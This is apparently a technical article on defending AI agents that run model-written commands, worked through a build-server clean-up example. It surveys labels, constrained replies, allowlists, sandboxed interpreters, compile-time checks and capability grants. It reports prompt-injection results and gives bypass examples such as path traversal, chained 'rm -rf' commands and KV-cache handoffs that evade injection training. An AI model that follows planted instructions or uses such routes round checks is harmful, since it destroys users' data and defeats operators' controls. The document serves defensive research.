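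Endorsing the called model's reply would be the simplest way to get the nested command past the label check on the build server, but it would also let every planted command through. Neither wrapper is a good alternative. The first would accept the command because nobody had endorsed it before, and the second would reject it unless it matched a command on the list.

### The banking benchmark

Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, writes its code and chooses its endorsements before it reads any real data. They tested it with three models on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times per model under each of nine attacks. Randori resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs.

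Both successful attacks were on the same task with GPT-5.2. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the file because the user had told it to act on the file. Without endorsement, the label check blocked this attack, but it would have blocked payment of a genuine bill too.

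The labels mattered less than the total suggests. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the agent's plan would never contain, so planning before reading was usually enough to stop it. In the other 47 combinations, the attack succeeded in two of 423 runs.

The next table compares how often the agents completed the user's task, in percent, with the two models the researchers used for both systems.

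| Agent | Model | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 75.0 | 65.0 |
| Randori, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6 | 59.5 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7 | 71.1 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5 | 41.5 |

Randori with its checks on scored about as well as CaMeL with its checks off. Turning on CaMeL's checks roughly halved its score. Because there were only 16 tasks, the margins of error without an attack are around 20 points or more, so small differences mean little. Some of CaMeL's runs under attack failed to complete, and the table leaves them out.

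Endorsement explains part of Randori's advantage over CaMeL. When the researchers removed it, Randori's score with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 64.6% to 54.2%, still well above CaMeL's 37.5%. Randori enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies, which may account for some of the remaining gap.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes an agent that loses about as much as CaMeL does. In this agent, a subagent that has read untrusted data can still call tools, subject to its label. Garby and colleagues report that the agent completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 with its policies on. Some of the tasks require information flows that no secure policy would allow.

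### A reader with three possible answers

A harness can also restrict the quarantined model's output. Eisenach and colleagues describe such a reader for their L3M harness. An agent that sorts bug reports must determine whether a report on a public web page describes a parser fault. The agent doesn't open the page. A small program fetches it and gives it to a new subagent, along with one question. The subagent has no access to the project or the network. The program reduces the subagent's reply to `yes`, `no` or `unclear` and passes only that word to the first agent. It treats any other reply, a failure or a timeout as `unclear`.

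A planted instruction can take over the subagent completely, but the subagent has nothing to misuse. Because there are only three possible messages, the page can convey at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, to the first agent per call. This assumes that the first agent never opens the page itself and learns nothing else, for example from how long the call took.

The limit applies to each call, so an attacker's influence can grow with each additional call. If the agent asks about 20 pages and one attacker wrote them all, the attacker can choose among 3²⁰ combinations of answers, which is about 3.5 billion, or 32 bits. That much influence may be harmless if each answer only sorts one bug report, but not if each answer decides whether to delete a folder.

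*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows more kinds of reply. The quarantined agent may return whole numbers, decimals, true or false, or a choice from a fixed list, but never free text. For a shopping agent, the quarantined agent turns each product review into two numbers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. An instruction in a review can still distort those numbers, but it doesn't reach the agent that makes the purchase. The design also keeps lists of values short, since a long list of numbers could encode a hidden message.

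### A menu for the build server

The build-server agent can use the same idea. Instead of asking for a command, its outer string can ask for a choice among commands that the developer has already written:

```
menu = {
  "old_builds": "find /srv/builds -type f -mtime +30 -delete",
  "temp_files": "find /srv/builds/tmp -type f -mtime +7 -delete",
  "nothing":    "true"
}
choice = ask("Which clean-up do these notes call for? "
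             "Answer old_builds, temp_files or nothing.",
             read("notes.txt"))
if choice not in menu:
    choice = "nothing"
run(menu[choice])
```

The shell command `true` does nothing. If a contractor plants an instruction to delete the whole build folder, the called model may repeat it word for word, but the program will replace the reply with `nothing`. The original arrangement gave the contractor much more control over the reply. The correct `find` command has 43 characters, and with 95 printable characters to choose from, a free reply of that length can carry up to about 280 bits. The menu limits the reply to 1.58 bits.

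The choice still depends on untrusted notes, so a system with labels would give it label U, and `run` would reject the command it selects. The developer has to endorse the choice, which is reasonable here because it has only three possible values and the developer approved a command for each. But the number of bits in a choice is a poor measure of the harm it can do, since one bit could be enough to select a drastic command.

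With a fixed menu, the agent no longer runs a nested action string, and it loses the ability to act on details nobody planned for. For example, the menu has no command for a note that the builds have moved to another disk, or that one customer's release must stay. Someone has to foresee each case and write a command for it, or the agent has to stop and ask.

A developer could recover some of this flexibility with typed arguments, such as the number of days in `-mtime`. But if the called model may return any whole number, a planted note can make it return 0, and the shell will delete everything at least a day old. Limiting the model to a short list of values, such as 30, 60 or 90, avoids this. A list of folder names is riskier if contractors can create folders, because the names are then untrusted text too. The developer could give each folder a number and have the called model return the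 number instead.

### Permitted answers that are wrong

None of these methods ensures the answer is correct. A contractor could write in notes.txt that a project has finished when it hasn't. That note isn't an instruction, and a called model that reads it properly will choose `old_builds`. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs of this kind from what their method is meant to stop, and Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge that a "no" can still be wrong.

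*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied CaMeL's design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plan contains a branch for each situation the agent might meet, and an attacker can use something like a fake button to send the agent down a branch that is valid but harmful. The paper named this problem branch steering.

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) measured how often branch steering attacks succeed. The attacks they could run against ordinary agents succeeded 94.4% of the time against a single-model agent and 89.5% against a two-model agent, so keeping the plan away from untrusted text barely helped. Their system, COBRA, fixes in advance which destinations, tools and values each branch may use. It reduced the success rate to 0% and kept 97% of the two-model agent's performance on normal tasks.

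For the 0% figure, Zingrillo and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke the rules for its branch, so a bad choice that the rules allow wouldn't count. On the build server, COBRA's approach could keep a deletion inside the build folder, but it couldn't detect that the project was still active. To check this, the agent would need a trusted source, such as the build system's own list of active projects.

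### Labels that spread

Labels can also block too much. A join never makes a value more trusted, so an agent that keeps its memory tends to become less trusted as it works, which security researchers call label creep. In one of Costa and colleagues' Slack tasks, the planner fetched a list of channels it didn't need, which made the conversation untrusted.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how sensitive labels spread among groups of agents. On tasks with 20 tool calls, they compared several layouts of five agents with an ideal layout in which agents could pass results directly to whichever agent needed them. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, sending messages through a central agent exposed about 5 percentage points more of the calls to a sensitive label than the ideal layout did. Arranging the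 agents in a ring exposed about 3 points more than the ideal.

Labels spread less when there were more agents and when only a few of them had the sensitive tools. But more agents can mean many more connections to monitor, and labels kept spreading even in the ideal layout. The simulation shows that rearranging the agents isn't enough and that developers also need a safe way to lower labels. It used no language models and counted labelled calls rather than failed tasks, so it doesn't measure how much work a real system would lose.

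Another approach is to estimate which inputs a model actually used and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (November 2026) tested this on AgentDojo with a small model, Qwen3-8B, and reports that it removed half of the unnecessary labels but missed necessary ones in 3.9% of episodes. A missed label could let untrusted text pass as trusted, so this method lacks the certainty that makes labels attractive. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the choice of which parts of a model's context to label separately as an unsolved problem, because a model reads text from many sources as one stream.

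### Passing on internal state instead of text

All of these methods depend on a called model returning something the harness can read, which may not remain true. When a model reads text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, and researchers have found ways to translate one model's cache into a form that another model can use. A subagent could read a web page and return its translated cache instead of a written summary, so that the calling agent doesn't have to process the page's text itself.

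*Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model follows instructions planted in text that another model has read and handed over as a cache. The main model, Meta-SecAlign-8B, is trained to resist prompt injection and followed 0.4% of the planted instructions when it read the text itself. When a smaller model without that training read the text and passed on its cache, the main model followed about 30% with the standard methods for translating the cache and up to 44.2% with another. The main model had learned to ignore instructions in text it processed itself, and the handoff skipped that processing.

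The researchers also built a defence that corrects the translated cache. With this defence, harmful requests sent through an attacker-controlled model succeeded at a rate within 4.5 points of the normal rate, though an attacker who retrained the sending model could still bypass it.

The 1.58-bit limit no longer applies when the called model returns a cache, because a program can't check a cache against a menu as it can a word. A harness could still label the whole cache as untrusted, but any conversation that used it would then become untrusted too. For the build-server agent, it is safer to have the called model return a word. This gives up the speed of a cache handoff, which in one NVIDIA design cut the time to take in the context by a factor of 2.7 to 25.

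## Checking the inner string before it runs

If a job is too varied for a fixed menu of commands, the called model has to write the command itself, and the harness has to decide whether to run it. The harness can parse the command, compare it with a list of permitted operations or compile it. These checks don't depend on where the text came from, so they can catch the model's own mistakes as well as planted commands. They test a command's form much better than its purpose.

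### Where the check belongs

A check on the build-server agent's outer string can't examine the `find` command, which doesn't exist yet. The check has to come after the called model replies and before the shell starts, which means putting it inside `run`:

```
def run(command):
    if not permitted(command):
        raise Rejected(command)
    return shell(command)
```

`run` calls `permitted` on every command, whichever model wrote it and however deeply it is nested. If the agent had to call `permitted` in its outer string, it could leave the call out.

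Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They applied the rule to start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation, and they distrusted systems that save time by reusing an earlier decision, because the permission may have changed since. In an agent, recovery includes repairs and retries. SPELL, for example, repairs some function names before it runs a program, so a check on the model's original text would miss the repair.

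*Agenra* (2026) applies the rule to tool calls. Its Python layer forwards each call to a core written in Lean, which compares the call with the state of the task before the tool runs.

A product that checks every command its main model writes can still miss inner strings. Anthropic explains in its documentation for the coding agent Claude Code that a permission rule for shell commands matches the text Claude writes. Suppose Claude writes `python tidy.py`, and that script calls another model and runs the reply in the shell. The rule is compared with `python tidy.py` but not with the reply, so the developer of `tidy.py` would have to make the script check the reply before running it.

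### Parsing the reply

The weakest check shows only that the text is a valid command. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) measured three such checks on 9,930 shell commands for 482 tools. The first has the shell parse the command without running it. The second looks for the named program on the machine, and the third compares the command's options with those in the program's help text. One-fifth of the commands were valid, and Althoubi had altered the rest to make them invalid.

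Together, the checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0% of the valid ones. They took a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command once the help text was in memory, so checking all 156 strings in the earlier example would take about 0.4 seconds. The first two checks alone caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. The third check caused all the wrong rejections, because the program that read the help texts missed some real options. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command that fails either of the first two checks and only warning when it fails the third.

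A refined version ignores any option with one dash and several letters, which lowered false alarms to 7.0% without missing any more errors. But the benchmark contained no errors in options of this form. Most `find` options have this form, including `-type`, `-mtime` and `-delete`, so on the build server this version would add little to the first two checks.

A developer can go further and write a grammar for the commands the job needs:

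```
command ::= find FOLDER -type f -mtime +DAYS -delete
FOLDER  ::= /srv/builds | /srv/builds/tmp
DAYS    ::= 30 | 60 | 90
```

`run` would then reject the faulty command with `-mtime -30`, the one with `-delete` at the front, and the one that makes a backup first. But this grammar accepts only six commands, so the called model is really picking one from a fixed list and writing it out in full.

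Loosening the grammar brings back some of the risk. If FOLDER can be any path that begins with `/srv/builds`, the grammar also accepts `/srv/builds/../archive`. The two dots mean "go up one folder", so this path leads to `/srv/archive`, where the company keeps its backups. The harness has to work out which folder a path leads to, then check whether that folder is permitted.

How the model expresses an action also affects how many mistakes a harness can catch. Althoubi tested this with 640 edits to 224 Python files, changing the files slightly between writing an edit and applying it. After a shift of one line, edits that referred to line numbers corrupted 99.1% of the files without an error message. Edits that quoted the code they were replacing never changed the wrong place, as long as the program required an exact match and refused ambiguous ones. However, only 17.6% of these edits still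 worked across all the changes tested. For a nested action string, refusing an edit is usually better than risking a wrong one, because the harness can report the refusal to the model and request another edit.

Althoubi's checks are designed for an agent that makes mistakes, not one that tries to get around them. A planted command with correct syntax and real options passes all three.

### Lists of permitted commands

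An allowlist names the permitted commands, and the harness blocks everything else or asks a person about it. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this to a list of forbidden operations because forgetting an entry in an allowlist makes a legitimate command fail, which the user soon notices. An entry missing from a list of forbidden operations lets a harmful command run, perhaps without anyone noticing. This was part of the flaw in Semantic Kernel, where Microsoft's list of dangerous names was incomplete.

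One line of shell text can contain several commands, so the harness also has to find them all. OpenAI's *Rules*, a page of the Codex documentation, gives the example `git add . && rm -rf /`. A user who allows `git add` has not agreed to the second command, which would delete everything on the machine. Codex splits simple scripts like this one into separate commands, checks each against the rules and applies the strictest result.

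If a script contains variables, wildcards, loops or substitutions, Codex treats the whole script as one call to the shell instead of splitting it into commands, and the outcome depends on the rules for calling the shell. A rule that allows `git add` therefore doesn't approve the script, but a rule that forbids `rm` doesn't match an `rm` inside it either.

A substitution is the shell's own way of writing a nested action string. If `ask` were a command-line program, the build-server example could look like this:

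```
sh -c "$(ask 'Write one command that removes old builds' < notes.txt)"
```

The shell runs `ask`, puts its output where the parentheses were, and runs it as a command. Claude Code looks inside substitutions when it applies rules that forbid a command or require approval, so a rule about `ask` would take effect. But even a perfect parser could not detect the `find` command in this line, because `ask` hasn't produced it yet.

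In Claude Code, a rule that allows every command beginning with `find` doesn't cover `find` commands that use `-delete` or `-exec` (which runs another program on each file). In manual mode, the user has to approve each of these commands or write a rule for its exact text. An exact rule works for a clean-up command that is the same every week, but it is of little use when the called model writes a new command each time.

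Other rules may allow more commands than the people who wrote them expect. `devbox run` starts whatever command follows it, so a rule that allows `devbox run *` also allows `devbox run rm -rf .`, which empties the current folder. Anthropic calls patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments "fragile", and warns that a rule isn't a security boundary around a program because the same program can start in other ways.

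### Restricted interpreters and safe transpilation

A harness can also run the reply in an interpreter that lacks the dangerous operations. Pydantic's *Monty* is an interpreter for a subset of Python, built to run code that models write. The code cannot access the file system or network and can affect the outside world only through functions the harness passes in. A build-server harness might pass in `list_builds` and a version of `delete_build` that refuses any path outside the build folder.

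Monty also limits memory and running time. According to documentation on Mintlify, it can check types before execution. Pydantic measured 0.80 milliseconds to start a new Monty session and 195 milliseconds to start a local Docker container, which isolates a program along with its own copy of the file system. The comparison favours Monty because its sessions came from a pool prepared in advance, while each container started from scratch.

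*STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the bank Capital One that also supports a configurable subset of Python. It works like a transpiler, which translates source code into other source code. The system first parses the model's code into a tree, with a node for each assignment, loop or function call. It checks the tree against the developer's list of permitted language features and tools, then executes it one statement at a time, with extra controls such as time limits on tool calls. If the system blocks the code, the model that wrote it receives an explanation generated by another model.

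Shinde and colleagues tested STELP on 634 Python programs. They took 164 safe programs from a standard coding benchmark and had a model insert weaknesses, such as endless loops or unsafe uses of `eval`, to make 470 unsafe ones. STELP blocked all the unsafe programs and ran 98.1% of the safe ones. Meta's CodeShield, which scans for known dangerous patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the safe ones.

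The comparison somewhat favors STELP, because Shinde and colleagues wrote its configuration to permit only what those same safe programs needed. A developer can do this when the tasks are known in advance. More varied tasks would require a longer list, and more harmful programs might pass, or more useful ones might fail.

The added delay is usually negligible. On 262 programs, STELP took longer than ordinary Python by a median of 0.19 milliseconds and a mean of 4.93 milliseconds, and the longest delay was 520 milliseconds. Loops slow down most because STELP applies the controls again on each iteration. In a separate test of the feedback, the model repaired 90.2% of the programs in fewer than two retries, while about 8% needed more than ten.

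A more serious drawback of executing one statement at a time is that earlier statements can take effect before STELP blocks a later one. In one of Shinde and colleagues' examples, a program searches Wikipedia, adds an entry to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP detects some violations in the tree before anything runs, but it stops this program only "once the unsafe line is reached", when the database entry may already exist. A clean-up program could delete a folder before STELP blocked its next line, and a corrected version would start with the folder gone.

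### Type checking in the surrounding program

LACUNA avoids this kind of partial execution by compiling the whole reply before running any of it. In simplified form, with `source` standing for the surrounding code and its gap, an `agent` call works like this:

```
def agent(task, type, variables, source):
    errors = []
    for attempt in range(max_attempts):
        code = model(task, type, variables, source, errors)
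        complete = source.with_gap_filled(code)     # splice
        compiled = compile(complete)                # recompile
        if compiled.ok:
            return load_and_run(compiled, variables)
        errors = compiled.errors                    # retry
    raise CompileFailure(errors)
```

This step uses the same compiler and settings as the original program, so the model's code must follow the same rules as the developer's. The compiler rejects a reference to a variable that doesn't exist, a missing value where the program needs text, or a function call with the wrong kind of argument. Zhao and colleagues tested the mechanism on about 400 prepared pairs of program and snippet, and it correctly accepted or rejected all of them.

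Their bank-balance example shows why it matters that the compiler examines the whole snippet first. The program contains these lines:

```
var balance: Int = 100
agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")
```

Suppose the model returns this code:

```
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The first line is fine, but the second produces text where the program requires a whole number. The compiler rejects both lines, so the balance stays at 100. If the model then corrects its second line, the new version subtracts 50 once. If the first line had already run, the retry would have reduced the balance to 0.

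This protection covers only code that the compiler rejects. A snippet can compile and then fail halfway because the disk is full, and whatever it did before failing is not undone. Nesting adds another gap, because an accepted snippet might change the balance and then make an `agent` call of its own. The change takes effect before the called model has written the inner snippet, so it remains even if the compiler rejects every version of that snippet. The compiler check prevents any part of a rejected snippet from running, but it doesn't guarantee that a chain of snippets runs either in full or not at all.

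On BrowseComp-Plus, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the snippets. The agent needed 0.7 retries per question on average, and two-thirds of the questions needed none. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the check doesn't reduce accuracy, but they didn't run the agent without it, so the experiment can't establish this.

The second benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer-service conversations in which the agent must use tools and follow a company's policies. On the retail tasks, the compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's snippets, and each task needed an average of 7.1 new versions. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved by LACUNA and by the benchmark's reference agent, which calls the same tools directly.

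| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reference agent | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, LACUNA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reference agent | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 80.9 | 58.8 | 52.6 | 43.9 |
| Airline | 75.5 | 70.0 | 56.0 | 38.0 |
| Telecom | 100.0 | 88.6 | 15.8 | 14.9 |
| Telecom workflow | 95.4 | 83.3 | 21.1 | 24.6 |
| All 392 tasks | 90.0 | 76.0 | 33.2 | 29.1 |

LACUNA's agent scored 76.0% and the reference agent 90.0%, a difference of about 55 of the 392 tasks. That is far more than chance would explain, so the results are not "on par", as Zhao and colleagues describe them. The type check may not account for the whole difference, since LACUNA's model also had to write Scala, while the reference agent only filled in tool calls. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models have seen less Scala than Python in training. Gemini's results fit this explanation, because the compiler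 rejected only 3.2% of its retail snippets but 89% of those for the harder telecom tasks. Rejected snippets do no damage, but an agent makes very little progress when nearly all of its snippets fail to compile.

### Programs that state their permissions

A type can describe what code may do as well as what it returns. In Eisenach and colleagues' L3M harness, an agent can write a small Lean program, called a sealed program, which the harness offers as a new tool the next time the agent starts. The program must declare each kind of access it needs, such as reading files or fetching web pages, and its type prevents it from using any other kind. A person can therefore see what the program may do without reading its code. A program that counts the TODO comments in a source folder needs to declare only that it reads files. With that declaration, it would not compile if it also tried to fetch a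 web page.

The harness makes three checks when it loads a program:

- The program must be a single expression of a restricted form and use only functions that the harness admits.
- It must have the type of a sealed program, so it can use only the access it declares.
- The declared access must be of a kind that programs may have, and the agent must already hold permission for it.

The harness checks the program's form before the compiler analyzes the program's meaning, because Lean source can run code during that analysis. Rejecting the program afterwards wouldn't undo that code's effects. A developer who relies on a compiler to check untrusted text also has to make sure that compiling it is safe.

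A sealed program gives an agent a new tool but no new permissions. Eisenach and colleagues have proved properties of individual checks, for instance that an accepted program directly names only admitted functions. They haven't proved that all the checks together would contain a malicious program, but they argue this from the design and support it with tests. Strictly, a program the agent writes out in full is not an inner string, but the same checks would apply if the text came from a called model.

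So far the measured benefit is small. Eisenach and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 three attempts at each of 37 Terminal-Bench tasks, without a shell. It solved 10 tasks (27.0%) when it could load its own programs and 9 (24.3%) when it could not. They hadn't adjusted the agent's instructions to encourage it to write programs, so the difference might grow. With a shell, the same harness solved 41.7%. The build-server agent would face the same trade-off, because a sealed program can't run `find` and would have to use the harness's own file functions.

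### A valid command for the wrong files

All these checks can pass a command that does the wrong thing. Suppose LACUNA reaches the line `val old: List[String] = agent("find the build files older than 30 days")`. The model could fill the gap with either of these snippets:

```
files.filter(f => f.ageInDays > 30).map(f => f.path)
files.filter(f => f.ageInDays < 30).map(f => f.path)
```

Both return a list of file names, so both compile. The second selects the recent builds, and the program then deletes them. Because LACUNA requests a new version only after a compiler error, this mistake never triggers a retry. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest types that also specify properties of the result, such as the range a number must fall within.

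In this example, the developer can already test such a property with ordinary code. The called model returns a list of files rather than a deletion command, and a fixed program checks that each file is in the build folder and over 30 days old before deleting it. This catches the reversed comparison whether it came from a mistake or from a planted note. But someone had to think of the condition beforehand. If the user asked the agent to keep all release builds and nobody wrote a test for that, an old release build would pass the check and be deleted. Catching that conflict would require a person who knew what the user had asked for, or another model given the user's request.

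### Code that starts another program

A check on source code also can't cover instructions that the code hands to a separate program. Zhao and colleagues note that code can get around LACUNA's type check by starting an external process or by using reflection, which finds functions by name while the program runs. They recommend Scala's safe mode, which forbids both. Safe mode would also prevent the model's code from running a shell command such as `find` directly.

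The separate program can look harmless. In an example from *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026), a coding agent calls a tool named `validate_patch`, which checks a code change as advertised and then silently deletes a system file that holds group passwords. Neither the tool call nor its output contains anything suspicious. When Joos and Pradel tested existing defences on this case, a set of fixed rules let the call through and blocked seven legitimate ones. Another defence monitored the tool as it ran, but detected the deletion and stopped the process only after the file was gone.

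Their own system, AgentBouncer, moves the check to the operating system. A program has to make a system call to open or delete a file, and AgentBouncer intercepts each call before the operating system carries it out. Fixed rules settle the common cases, and a language model decides the rest, based on the user's task and the agent's reason for using the tool. If AgentBouncer refuses a call, the program receives an ordinary permission error and can continue. In the example, the file survived and the agent finished its task.

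Joos and Pradel ran 340 attacks on an agent through planted instructions or malicious tools, scripts or tests. AgentBouncer reduced the number that succeeded from 338 to 36. When there was no attack, the agent solved 72.9% of its tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.5% without it. AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds and $0.0036 to each of these tasks.

On the build server, this design would apply to the `find` command and anything it started, however deeply nested. But AgentBouncer saves time by reusing earlier decisions, and its model can extend an approval from one file to its whole folder. If the model approved deleting one old build and extended that approval to `/srv/builds`, the approval would also cover deleting the recent builds.

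## Limiting what the inner string can do

A mistaken approval from AgentBouncer does harm only if the command has permission to delete the recent builds. Developers can restrict that permission in advance. To decide how much to restrict it, they assume the called model has returned a bad command and every check has missed it, so the damage depends only on what the command can access.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

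When `run` starts `find`, the operating system decides what `find` may delete based on the user account it runs under, so the command only has to name a file. This is called ambient authority. Any code in a process can do whatever the process may do, even if its task doesn't require it. If the agent's account can also write to `/srv/archive`, any inner string can delete the backups there.

The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable value that code must hold to perform a given effect. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described the idea in 1966. Suppose the developer replaces the shell with a small interpreter and gives the called model's code one value, `builds`, which stands for the build folder. The inner string might then be this:

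```
for f in builds.files():
    if f.age_in_days > 30:
        f.delete()
```

This code can't delete the backups, because it holds no value that stands for them. Writing `"/srv/archive"` would only produce text. The language must also offer no other route to the file system, which rules out ordinary Python, where any code can call `open`. An interpreter such as Monty, which gives code only the functions the harness passes in, is a better fit. The handle's methods must be limited too. If `builds` had a method that returned its parent folder, the code could reach everything in `/srv`.

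Trusted code can make a narrower handle from a wider one. If the developer passes in `builds.older_than(30)` and the model gets the comparison backwards, the program deletes nothing, because the handle contains no recent files. But the handle doesn't protect an old release build that the user wanted to keep, because code with the correct comparison would delete it.

Capabilities also solve the problem of Hardy's compiler, which used its own permissions to open whatever file the user named. With capabilities, the user would have to supply a handle for the output file, and a user without a handle for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

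A shell command such as `find` can't work this way, because it receives a path as text and gets its permissions from the account that runs it. A developer who keeps using the shell has to restrict that account or run the command in a sandbox.

### Grants that narrow down a chain

Limiting the first agent achieves little if the agents it starts can do more. OpenClaw's subagents could use almost every tool by default, and a child in Quine inherits its parent's environment variables, which often hold passwords and access keys.

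In L3M, every agent has a grant, the set of things it is permitted to do. When the agent starts, the harness creates a capability token for each permission in the grant. The file token lists the folders the agent may write to, and the network token lists the hosts it may contact. Every operation on files or the network requires the matching token, and the harness doesn't offer the model any tool whose token is missing.

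To start a child, an agent has to propose a grant for it. The harness looks up the parent's grant and refuses the request if the proposed grant includes any permission the parent lacks. Suppose the build server used these rules, and the first agent could write to `/srv/builds` and fetch pages from one package server. It could start a child that writes only to `/srv/builds/tmp` and has no network access. If a planted note led that child to request a helper with access to all of `/srv/builds`, the harness would refuse, even though the first agent has that access.

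A person issues the first grant, and no agent can issue one to itself. Eisenach and colleagues give the example of a project file that says agents may push changes to the main branch. A model that reads the file may try to push, but the attempt fails because the harness checks its own record of grants.

They proved several of these rules in Lean. Each proof has limits:

| Rule | What the proof covers | What it leaves to other safeguards |
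|---|---|---|
| A child's grant lies within its parent's | The check on each request for a child | Changes a person makes to grants later |
| No agent grants to itself | Every record of grants that agents' own tools can write | An agent with an unsandboxed shell, which could edit the record directly |
| A token exists only if the grant allows it | The creation of tokens when an agent starts | Forged tokens, which a check on the source code blocks |
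| A file tool can't name a path outside the agent's folders | The text of the path | Links that lead elsewhere, which the harness checks as it opens a file |

The last rule would block `/srv/builds/../archive`, the path that got past the loosened grammar for `find` commands.

Extending the first rule to a whole tree of agents is harder because a child also receives access to its parent's own branches in the shared Git repository, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. After a single step, a descendant's grant is therefore no longer within the first agent's stored grant. Eisenach and colleagues proved a weaker bound that adds each ancestor's own branches and mailboxes to the first agent's stored grant.

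The proofs also rely on the Lean compiler, the Linux kernel, six small files of C code and the programs the harness starts, such as Git. No theorem covers a whole session.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, narrows grants by calculation instead of refusal. A scope has four parts: the resources R an agent may use, the action types A it may perform, the classes of data D it may handle, and the combinations of actions X that it must not perform. A child's scope combines its parent's with the one defined for its role:

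```
(R₁, A₁, D₁, X₁) ⊓ (R₂, A₂, D₂, X₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)
```

The child gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, along with every prohibition from either. A child whose role specifies more permissions than it can have still starts, but without the extra ones. This is convenient, but a clean-up agent might be halfway through its work when it reaches a step it lacks permission to perform. L3M refuses to start such a child, so the parent gets the refusal before any work begins.

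Muruaga proves that the set of resources within reach never grows from one agent to the next. It may stay the same, however, so a long chain is no safer than a short one unless someone defines narrower roles. Muruaga wrote the proof by hand and leaves a machine-checked version for future work.

### Confinement by scope in LACUNA

LACUNA limits a snippet to the capabilities available at the point in the program where the gap is. This relies on capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala that records in a function's type which capabilities the function uses. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with two calls:

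```
withIO { io => agent("read /etc/hosts using io") }
withIO { io => agent("return a file reader using io") }
```

`withIO` creates a value, `io`, that permits file access, and the program can use `io` only between the braces. In the first call, the model writes code that reads the file and returns its contents. The result is plain text, so the compiler accepts the snippet.

In the second call, the model returns a function, `(p: String) => readFile(io, p)`. The function hasn't read anything yet, but it keeps `io`. If it left the braces, later code could use it to read any file after the developer meant file access to end. The compiler gives the function the type `String ->{io} String`, in which `{io}` records the capability it keeps. Since `io` doesn't exist outside the braces, the type of the result can't include it, and the compiler rejects the snippet before any of it runs.

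This lets a developer give an agent different permissions at different stages. For example, one `agent` call could allow reading files and the next could allow using the network. The second snippet couldn't read a file through a function left over from the first. Nested snippets follow the same rule.

To test these limits, Zhao and colleagues ran AgentDojo's attacks against LACUNA agents that had only the capabilities each task required. In 949 trials per model, seven attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro and one with o4-mini-high. For comparison, they quote CaMeL's own paper, which reports no successful attacks with Gemini and one with o4-mini-high. Across all four sets of tasks, LACUNA completed about 57% of user tasks with Gemini and 59% with o4-mini-high, while CaMeL completed about 45% and 76%.

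Zhao and colleagues consider the successful attacks consistent with a known limit of the method, which can't stop a model from misusing a capability that the task needs. For example, an agent that has to send messages can send one to the wrong person. The comparison doesn't include an agent without capability limits, so it's unclear how many of the other attacks the limits stopped and how many the models would have ignored anyway.

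### Two permissions that are harmful together

Capture checking confines file access to the braces, but the text from the first call can leave them. If a later snippet has network access, it can send that text anywhere the network capability allows. An agent on the build server might need to read a settings file that contains a password, and to post a message when the clean-up is finished. Each permission is reasonable, but an agent with both can post the password.

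Muruaga's system, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), therefore keeps a record of the kinds of action that have already happened in a session. A gateway outside the model compares each new action with that record. The rule for pairs works like this:

```
def admit(action, done, forbidden):
    for earlier in done:
        if {earlier, action} in forbidden:
            return False
    done.add(action)
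    return True
```

If `forbidden` contains the pair "read a secret, send outside", an agent that has done one can't do the other. The record covers the whole chain, so the rule also applies when one subagent reads the secret and another tries to send it. Because pairs have no order, the gateway also blocks an agent from reading a secret after it has sent a message outside, even a harmless one. APC can also forbid longer, ordered sequences, such as reading a secret, writing it to a shared file and then sending the file to a colleague.

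Muruaga proves that no permitted sequence of actions can lead to a forbidden outcome. If an outcome requires both actions in a forbidden pair, the first is on record when the second arrives, so the gateway refuses the second. The proof assumes that the list of forbidden pairs covers every outcome the developer wants to prevent, that the list doesn't change during the session, and that the gateway handles one action at a time, since two subagents could otherwise both pass the check before either action was on record. A task that openly calls for both actions can lift the restriction on a pair before the session starts, and the rule then doesn't protect against that combination.

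The evaluation's 3,154 instances come from six tests. Of these, 1,454 are fixed cases from two public benchmarks, 949 are AgentDojo runs that measure useful work, and 609 are AgentDojo runs that measure security. The two AgentDojo groups overlap. The remaining 142 are Muruaga's own tests of delegation chains and attacks.

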